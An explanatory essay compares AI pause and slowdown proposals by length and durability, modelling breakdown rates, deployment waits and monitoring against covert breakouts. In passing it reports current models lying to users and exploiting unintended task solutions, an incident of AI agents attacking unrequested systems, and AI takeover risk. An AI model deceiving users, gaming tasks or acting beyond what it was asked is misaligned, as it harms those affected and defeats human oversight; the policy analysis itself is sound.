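# Length versus durability in proposals to pause AI development

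## What AI pause proposals ask for, and how a pause can end early

An AI pause is a halt to making frontier AI more capable. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. People may keep using existing systems during a pause. In a slowdown, progress continues, but more slowly than it otherwise would. Researchers and campaigners have proposed both kinds of measure since 2023, and the heads of two leading AI companies added their own in 2026. The proposed lengths range from two weeks to several decades.

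Every proposal to pause AI development has a nominal length, which is how long the pause should last on paper. It also has a durability, which is how likely the pause is to stay in force and be obeyed until a given date. A ten-year treaty that a signatory abandons in its second year had a long nominal length but poor durability. Anyone who proposes a pause has to decide how much durability to risk for a longer pause, or how much length to risk for a more durable one.

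### Why people want a pause

Developers train a modern AI system with an automated process that adjusts the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, until the system performs well. Training takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Researchers measure a training run's compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. Compute matters to pause proposals because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can look for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their whole scheme on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI.

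Training also gives rise to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Engineers don't write the system's behaviour line by line, and no one can set a goal by editing the weights by hand. Scher and colleagues point to current models that lie to their users and exploit unintended solutions to their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. Such faults are a nuisance in a weak system, but in a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, they could leave people unable to correct the system. Scher and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible result. MIRI is among the more worried groups in the field, but other researchers also see a serious risk. In a 2023 survey cited in the same paper, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an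 extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

The subject reached AI companies in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

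Supporters want the extra time for several purposes. Amodei puts alignment research first, and thinks even a year or two more before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants the public to have time to deliberate about how society uses the technology. Others would use a pause to build institutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog review of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, describes David Manheim's suggestion to pause only until there is a monitoring agency like the US Food and Drug Administration.

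### The proposals

The first widely known request for a pause was the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023 and thousands of people signed. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

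According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and that a six-month pause would leave everyone roughly where they started, or worse off. Some debaters instead wanted to pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the most informative models to study. Others wanted to wait until regulators were ready, or to stop altogether. Amodei's later view of 2023 is similar to the first of these positions. He compares alignment work on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

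*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a US law that would temporarily forbid companies from using a newly trained model to design its successor. Companies can normally do this as soon as training ends, so each generation speeds up the development of the next. The ban would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days and would apply to any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could extend it substantially. Each such model would have its own waiting period, which would expire automatically, but the law would remain in force until Congress repealed it.

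During the wait, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, so the measure is a slowdown, not a strict pause. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI). Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

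Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment that may grow longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training its next generation of models, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety progress disappoints. Both steps are voluntary. Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's, so they may notice if it breaks these commitments. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short and objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will match it.

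On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed limits with no fixed length. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026),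 in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the post as a roundabout way of setting no limits. That is harsh, since a threshold with a safeguard test could constrain laboratories, but whether it would depends on these missing details.

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, sets out a much longer timetable. In its Plan A, which the group recommends but does not forecast, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Companies in several countries then scale up slowly, with all AI research open to view, until a full pause from 2035 to 2040, when superintelligence arrives. According to Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), it would have arrived in 2030 without the two governments' action. Enforcement relies on research transparency and on verification, meaning inspection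 and measurement that let each party check that the others comply. Both are backed by a threat to destroy the hardware of anyone who breaks away, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction.

The dates in Plan A are narrative choices, and the same group now wants to move sooner. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes the waiting period but recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leadership seems determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The pause therefore has no fixed end date, and when it ends depends on the outcome of the negotiations.

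MIRI's draft agreement proposes the longest pause. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. A US–China Executive Council would govern the agreement and try to bring in nearly every other state. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took in early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Because algorithms improve, the same compute yields a stronger model each year, so the agreement would also restrict research. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The coalition would enforce the rules with export controls, visa bans and sanctions, and would disrupt forbidden projects if necessary.

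| Proposal | Nominal length | Who enforces it | Planned end | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least 6 months | Laboratories, or else governments | A date | No major laboratory complied |
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days per model | Anthropic | A date, for each model | Adopted as an experiment |
| Amodei's legal wait | 60 to 90 days per model, extendable | A US agency | A date, for each model | Outline for a law |
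| OpenAI's capability limits | None fixed | Not named | Proof of safeguards at each threshold | Proposal to other laboratories |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Deal in 2029, pause 2035–2040 | The US and China | Superintelligence in 2040 | Recommendation |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Potentially decades | Coalition under the US and China | When superintelligence can be safe | Draft text, with no political will behind it yet |

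### How a pause ends

A pause may end as its designers planned, either on a set date, such as the sixtieth day of a waiting period, or when a condition is met, such as proof that superintelligence can be safe. Either way, the pause has expired, and its designers can judge it by what people did with the time. A pause can also end early, through open defection, covert work or political reversal.

In open defection, a party resumes frontier development publicly. A company might announce that it will no longer wait, or a state might withdraw from a treaty and restart its data centres. The other parties know immediately that the pause has failed, and they can impose sanctions or resume development themselves.

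A pause can remain formally in force while one party secretly trains AI systems and gains on those that comply until it is discovered. Scher and colleagues make assurance against secret projects a key aim of their agreement, which their limits on unmonitored chips support. Private laboratories could also evade a pause. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, predicted that illegal laboratories would spring up inside pausing countries and remotely rent computing hardware in countries that had not joined. She also expected legal laboratories to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for instance with models that have fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but use them more efficiently. Such models would advance capabilities without breaking any rule, so a pause could lose most of its effect without formally ending.

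In a political reversal, the parties comply until a government changes its mind, perhaps after an election or under pressure from industry. Progress by countries outside the pause can prompt such a reversal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. Belrose expected pressure to lift a pause to grow as outsiders came closer to catching up, which would also make a gradual, careful restart difficult.

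Each way a pause can end early needs a different remedy. Chip inspections can expose covert work, but they can't stop a legislature from repealing a law. Sanctions may deter a state from withdrawing, if the states imposing them still believe in the pause. A pause that ends when the parties meet a condition has a further weakness, because someone has to judge when they have met it. A government that is tired of waiting could appoint judges who find the safeguards sufficient, and the pause would then seem to have ended as planned. OpenAI's evolving limits are vulnerable to this as long as no one has named the judge, and the parties to MIRI's treaty would face the same temptation for decades.

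### Longer demands and harder bargains

A longer pause provides more time if it holds, but it usually requires more parties to agree. Anthropic could adopt its 14-day wait by itself. A 60-day rule for every American laboratory would require Congress to act, Plan A would require agreement between the US and China, and MIRI's treaty would require agreement from almost every country. Of the current proposals in the table, only Anthropic's wait is in operation. Competition largely explains why Amodei recommends a longer wait than his company has accepted. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that delayed for long on its own could lose much of its position. Altman and Brockman ask for shared rules on similar grounds, saying that OpenAI's own pause in training its most capable models in September did real harm to its competitive position.

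Once states agree to a long pause, they still have to maintain it. Each additional year gives rivals more time to defect or hide a project, and a government that never wanted the agreement may come to power. Scher and colleagues think their scheme would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but concede that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it.

A modest demand is not always easy to win. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 was a small request, and it failed completely. Bold demands also don't always make agreement harder. Lifland argues that an early halt to AI research would show China that the United States is serious, which could help to win the longer deal. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei, however, worries that the pausing side would hand the lead to an authoritarian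 state. The dispute is partly about how Beijing would react, and nobody has much direct evidence about that. As of late 2026, the White House has moved to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, but this is only a small precedent and commits neither country to slow down.

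## How much delay a pause can be expected to deliver

Each extra year in an agreement adds delay only if the pause is still in force when that year comes. Weighting each year by the probability that the pause lasts until then helps compare a short, durable pause with a long, fragile one. A survival curve shows this probability for every date. Medical statisticians use the same kind of curve for patients, and engineers use it for machine parts.

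A pause should be judged by its expected effective delay, the average time by which it postpones a given level of AI capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing in much the same way, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a jurisdiction. Secret work during a pause and fast catch-up after it can both make the effective delay shorter than the time the pause is in force.

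### Expected time in force

Suppose that a pause has the same chance of breaking down on every day that it remains in force. The breakdown rate, h, expresses this chance per year, and statisticians call it the hazard rate. With h = 0.3 a year, the chance of a breakdown on any one day is about 0.3/365, or 0.08%. The pause survives t years only if it survives every day in between. Multiplying all those daily survival chances together gives, very nearly,

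S(t) = e^(−ht)

S(t) is the probability that the pause is still in force after t years, and e is about 2.718. With h = 0.3, the pause has a 74% chance of lasting at least one year and a 5% chance of lasting at least ten.

The expected time in force is the area under this curve up to the planned end. Each day of the plan contributes one day times the chance that the pause is still standing. For a nominal length of L years, the total is

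expected time in force = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

If the breakdown rate h is very small, the expected duration of the pause is close to its planned length L. As L grows, e^(−hL) shrinks towards zero and the expected duration approaches 1/h, which it can never exceed. A pause with a breakdown rate of 0.3 a year therefore lasts at most about 3.3 years on average, even if it is planned to last a century.

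Two hypothetical pauses illustrate this, with invented numbers because nobody has measured the breakdown rate of an AI pause. Pause A has a nominal length of one year and a breakdown rate of 0.05 a year. It has a 95% chance of running to its planned end, and its expected time in force is 0.98 years. Pause B has a nominal length of ten years and a breakdown rate of 0.3 a year. It has a 95% chance of collapsing early and a 50% chance of collapsing within 2.3 years, but its expected time in force is 3.2 years, more than three times that of Pause A.

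Making Pause B endless would add only about two months to its average delay, while halving its breakdown rate to 0.15 would add two years. Negotiators who believed these numbers should therefore spend very little effort on the end date and a great deal on inspections, penalties and whatever else keeps the parties in the agreement.

### When the shorter pause wins

Pause B's fragility alone is a poor reason to prefer Pause A. Pause B delivers far less delay than promised, but it would have to do much worse to deliver less than a year.

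A's best chance of delivering more delay than B is that it may be more likely to be adopted. A pause delays nothing unless governments or companies agree to it, so its expected delay is its expected time in force multiplied by the probability of adoption. A comes out ahead if its chance of adoption is more than about 3.25 times B's. If A has a 65% chance, for example, B needs only a little over 20% to match it. A larger gap is easy to imagine when one measure needs an act of Congress and the other needs a treaty between rival powers.

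Length could also raise the breakdown rate. A government willing to lose one year might start looking for a way out as soon as it had committed to ten. In the example, B's rate is already six times A's, but it would have to reach about 1.03 a year before B's expected delay fell to A's. At that rate, the typical ten-year pause would last less than nine months. B can deliver less expected delay than A only if the longer commitment weakens the pause during its first year. If B were as durable as A for that year, any delay after it would be a gain, even if B were very likely to break down soon afterwards.

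Finally, an early collapse might leave the world worse off than a planned ending would. If each early collapse does as much harm as losing d years of delay, B's lead over A disappears once d exceeds about 2.4 years, because B collapses much more often. Much of that harm could come from laboratories catching up quickly afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two cases. In the simpler one, which the formula above assumes, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause delays capabilities by as long as it lasts. In the other, laboratories return to where they would have been without the pause.

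### Progress that continues during a pause

Some frontier work may go on during a pause, in a hidden project or in a country that never joined. Let c be the speed of this work as a share of normal speed. Each year in force then postpones a capability level by only 1 − c years, so

expected effective delay = (1 − c) × (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

With c = 0.25, A delivers about 0.7 years and B about 2.4. The same discount shrinks both by the same proportion, so the ranking changes only if people cheat much more during B, the longer pause. If nobody cheated during A, hidden work during B would have to run at 69% of normal speed before B delivered less. Cheating probably would be worse under B, partly because a secret breakout gets easier as a pause goes on, but that much work would be hard to hide from inspectors. That speed is more plausible for a large country outside the agreement, which has no need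 to hide its work.

Estimates of c depend on how much progress slows when compute is scarce. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model of time horizon, the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon. A hidden project whose compute grew at a quarter of the usual rate would therefore have a c of about 0.25. The model makes the contestable assumption that better algorithms come from experiments and that experiments need compute, which rules out a runaway improvement in software on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems could find better algorithms with few experiments, even a small hidden project might move fast, and chip limits would give much less protection.

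Multiplying by 1 − c also overstates the loss when the cheat starts from behind. For example, a hidden project that is six months behind the frontier and moves at half the normal speed needs a full year to reach the level at which everyone else stopped. Pause A would be over by then and would lose nothing. Pause B would deliver 2.0 years on average, instead of the 1.6 that the simple multiplication gives. B's advantage over A falls from a factor of 3.25 to about 2, because the rival's initial lag helps the short pause more.

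An outsider's speed before a pause may be a poor predictor of its speed during one. Lifland and colleagues point out that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal, and weaker American models whose outputs they could use to train their own, a practice called distillation. The size of this effect matters a good deal for a pause by one country because it determines how much c falls when the leader stops.

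### Breakdown rates that change over time

A constant rate is a simplification, since a real pause could become weaker or stronger with age. The rate would rise if hiding a project became easier or voters lost patience, and fall if inspectors improved and governments got used to the arrangement. The arithmetic stays the same, except that the accumulated rate up to year t replaces ht in the survival curve.

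The table gives the expected time in force, in years, for three versions of Pause B at different nominal lengths. The steady version keeps its rate of 0.3. The weakening version has a rate of 0.1 for two years and 0.6 afterwards. The hardening version has a rate of 0.6 in its first year and 0.18 afterwards.

| Version of Pause B | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.86 | 1.98 | 3.17 | 3.33 |
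| Weakening | 0.95 | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.18 |
| Hardening | 0.75 | 1.67 | 3.20 | 3.80 |

All the ten-year pauses deliver about 3.2 years of expected delay, so they rank the same against Pause A. Whether a pause weakens or hardens with age matters when negotiators consider a shorter one as a compromise. If the pause weakens, a three-year version delivers 77% of the delay of the ten-year version, and it is the better demand if it is at least 1.3 times as likely to be adopted. If the pause hardens, the three-year version delivers only about half as much and needs to be 1.9 times as likely. Dropping the end date adds four days of expected delay to the weakening pause and seven months to the hardening one.

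A steep enough rise in B's rate can also bring A much closer to B. Suppose B matched A's rate of 0.05 for one year, then its rate jumped to 2 a year, after which B would last another six months on average. B would deliver 1.45 years of expected delay, and A would deliver more once adoption is taken into account if its chance of being adopted were only 1.5 times B's.

Nobody knows h, and this uncertainty favours long pauses. Suppose B's rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, which still averages 0.3. The ten-year version then delivers 4.8 years on average instead of 3.2, because the low rate adds far more time than the high rate takes away. Removing the end date now adds about six years, where before it added two months. A pause that has held for ten years is probably sturdy, so ending it on schedule would probably lose years of further delay. The claim that the end date hardly matters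 is therefore justified only if we are confident that the pause is fragile.

### A 60-day wait that everyone obeys

Even with perfect compliance, a measure can cause a delay very different from its nominal length. The best-studied case is Amodei's proposed wait before a new model may help to build its successor. Gould and Bostock tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how quickly AI reaches successive milestones as it speeds up its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

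Both delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model on the way to superintelligence, but they are much shorter than all the waits added together. Häggström calculated that total for Anthropic's 14-day rule as 6 × 14 = 84 days, assuming that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it and that no progress would happen during the waits. The simulated delay is less than half of that. Gould and Bostock attribute this to research continuing during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

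As a toy calculation, suppose AI systems do all the research, their speed is proportional to their capability, and capability would double every six months without a wait. A 16-fold gain would then take two years. Under a 60-day wait, laboratories always work with a model that is 60 days old and about 17% weaker than their newest. Each doubling takes a little over seven months, and the 16-fold gain arrives about five months late. Under a 14-day wait, the model in use is only about 5% weaker and the gain arrives about five weeks late. These results are close to those of the AI Futures Project's model, but that is partly luck, since its model is far more detailed. The mechanism is similar, though. A wait slows research by a small, constant proportion, so the delay grows for as long as the race continues.

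The same reasoning explains why a wait delays later milestones by more than earlier ones. Lifland, reporting for the group that built the model, gives a median delay under a 60-to-90-day wait of about two months to the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. For a 14-day wait, the delays are two weeks and four weeks.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing and resuming before a critical window, a period when extra time is most valuable, may add no time inside it and could even leave less. A wait sets laboratories back most when research is fastest, so much of its delay falls late, which may be useful. A one-off halt today would not have this timing.

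### What the model assumes

The simulated rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could keep using modest upgrades in its research and lose less time. The results are also medians of wide distributions, so quoting 126 days as if it were a measurement gives a false impression of precision.

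The length of the delay depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research, because a wait withholds only AI's help. Estimates of this speedup have changed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the same model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because of a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. If AI helps less than the current version assumes, a wait will cause less delay, although superintelligence would also be further off.

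Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to expect less delay. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have scaled up its research compute to make use of the extra AI labour, and that allowing for this brings the share below half. Tadepalli illustrates this with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and labour includes both people and AI, but the main finding does not depend on it. Under this formula, if a wait left a laboratory with 17% less effective labour, as in the toy calculation, progress would slow by only about 10%, because the laboratory would still have all its chips.

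In simulation, a 60-day wait produces a delay of about a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals in their current form would not provide the time he wants, whether or not that time would be enough. At the same ratio of delay to wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The true figure is probably higher, since each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of nine months. The clause in Amodei's outline that lets an agency extend the wait may matter more than the wait's initial length.

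### How the rules change the delay

A wait can be stricter or looser than its length implies. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, lists the choices a legislator would face. One is whether the rule blocks public release, use inside the company, or the training of later versions. Another is when the clock starts. Companies save many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and if the clock starts at an early checkpoint, part of the wait passes before training ends.

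Under Wang's preferred rule, nobody may use a checkpoint inside the company, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after an auditor receives its digital fingerprint. The developer could keep training it in the meantime. Wang decided against blocking further training because companies would then offer fewer checkpoints for testing, and because unused algorithmic ideas would accumulate. Allowing it makes the delay smaller, since companies can have the next model almost ready by the time the previous one's waiting period ends.

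Delaying a training run without stopping research achieves even less, because researchers can keep running experiments and improving their algorithms in the meantime. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

A cap on research compute limits experiments directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, have an auditor check the figures, and move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, the runaway acceleration that could follow once AI improves itself. They think a year would most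 likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more long-term and structural benefits, so Lifland and Dean would ideally combine the two.

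A cap has no fixed nominal length, but the delay it produces still depends on how long it lasts. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research before the cap. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting that to 15% with the same research labour would slow software progress to about 52% of its normal speed. The cap would then have to hold for about two years to produce one year of delay. If it broke down at the rate of Pause B, a cap planned for two years would produce about nine months of delay on average.

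## Why a secret breakout gets easier as a pause goes on

If the breakdown rate is constant, the third year of a pause is no riskier than the first. For secret cheating, that assumption probably makes long pauses look safer than they are. A party that cheats in the third year can use more chips and better algorithms than it had at the start, so it needs less time to reach the level at which everyone stopped. This shortens the response window, which is the time the other parties have to detect the breakout and act before it becomes decisive.

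In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how fast the window shrinks and when it becomes too short to sustain an agreement. Gan treats a pause as a bargain between two rival countries. Both must pay for monitoring, and each would gain by cheating if it could get away with it.

### The same gap takes less time to close

In Gan's model, the follower's AI is six months behind the leader's. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader's frontier, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. At the moment the leader stops, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

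A follower that is six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch a leader that has halted, because it has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own slow research. If that research runs at a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap at the halt is G, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

The ratio δG/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the time of the halt. Gan sets the catch-up time at 12 months, a figure the AI Futures Project suggested for its own scenario.

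If both countries halt, the gap between their best models stays the same, so an inspector comparing those models would see no change. But their data centres keep expanding to serve customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so the research speed available to a country that cheats doubles every year. A follower that breaks out at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.

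A deadline for detecting cheating can therefore become too long as a pause goes on. Suppose the parties agree at the start that inspectors must find any cheating within a year. A follower that breaks out at month 12 catches up 8.6 months later, so inspectors who find the breakout after ten months meet the deadline but are more than a month too late.

Gan's assumed growth in compute is close to the recent rate. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Using a seven-month doubling time in Gan's equations would make the dates below two to four months later. Growth could be slower still during a pause, since companies buy many of their chips to develop new models. Gan doesn't account for this effect.

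### How much monitoring keeps both sides in

Gan gives each country four possible outcomes. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them gets ahead unopposed. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival never answers | 20% | 3.2 |
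| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

The payoff for a mutual pause, for example, is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Both countries prefer this to a race, but each would do even better by cheating while the other waits, so without monitoring both race.

Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month. Their chance of catching it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat ends up in a race worth 1.0. If they miss it, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating is no better than complying when

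1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which rearranges to m ≥ 0.383/w. The number 0.383 is the logarithm of 2.2/1.5, and it measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. The monitoring needed for deterrence is this temptation divided by the window, so halving the window doubles it.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring the countries will accept. In Gan's example, monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than its gain from pausing instead of racing, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. So m can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month, which is one every 18 months on average. The rate they need reaches this limit when the window is 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

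| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Gan calls cooperation supportable up to month 18.9, meaning that until then neither country gains by cheating if it expects the other to comply. Cooperation isn't guaranteed even then, because a country that expects the other to race does best by racing too. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but monitoring would cost so much that both countries would be better off racing, which has a payoff of 1.0.

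Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation supportable until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the first day. The last supportable date also falls if the leader is slow to restart after a finding, from month 18.9 to month 14.8 with a one-month delay and to month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

These figures are for a pause planned to last 36 months. A cheat who started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so the weak stretch in Gan's example runs from month 18.9 to month 31.8. By the same reasoning, a pause planned for about 26 months would have no weak stretch, because less than seven months would remain when monitoring became too expensive. In a pause of 12 months or less, as in the earlier example of Pause A, the follower could never overtake the leader before the restart, even with no inspectors. The 26-month figure is only rough,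 because Gan does not work out the payoffs near a scheduled restart.

In this model, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause. With only that much monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The most monitoring the two countries would pay for lowers the chance of success to about 51%, and getting it below 10% would take about 3.5 times that much monitoring. Governments that fear a reckless rival, or one that misjudges its chances, would want far more monitoring than Gan's minimum, so they would need it to be much cheaper.

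### Rivals that are closer together

The main example favors the leader because the follower depends on borrowed ideas and so slows down as it catches up. A rival six months behind in capability but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two countries will buy, so no agreement can start at the baseline cost. At half that cost an agreement could start, but the window would soon become too short.

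When the countries are level, the window as defined so far is zero, because any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Gan instead asks how large a lead a breakout must open to be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country racing at full speed makes in its first 12 months, cooperation is supportable until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation is never supportable.

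On these numbers, a pause is also harder to keep when the leader has better prospects in a race. If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less by cooperating and more by breaking out, and the last supportable date falls to month 10.8.

### Adding safety research to the bargain

Gan's most practical suggestion is that both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and verify this along with the pause. Gan assumes that without this commitment, the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's speed. If the follower matches the leader, a pause that both countries obey becomes safer. If either country cheats, the follower goes back to its old programme, so the commitment makes cooperating more valuable without making cheating more valuable.

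In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matched research reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. Both figures depend on the assumption that the first country to complete the transition to AI that outperforms human scientists also ends the danger from the other country's AI. The same proportional cut would lower the 10% risk in the payoff table to 6.8% and raise the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6.

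That small rise reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each country will spend on monitoring. The window shrinks as fast as before, but the shortest workable window falls from 6.9 months to 5.4, so cooperation can last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The benefit disappears if verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 depends on assumed values, so it isn't a forecast. Gan states that the values for survival and control aren't based on evidence, and that the national payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative. Even the 12-month catch-up time is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement.

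The monitoring cost is open to question. At the baseline, deterring a breakout on the first day uses up 57% of what each country gains by cooperating. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about Plan A, report far smaller sums: single-digit billions of dollars for the initial verification hardware, and perhaps 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre. Two governments that took a 40% risk of catastrophe seriously would hardly notice that expense. But Gan counts only resources and leaves out the secrecy a country loses when a rival inspects its data centres. Security services may well consider that loss more serious than the expense.

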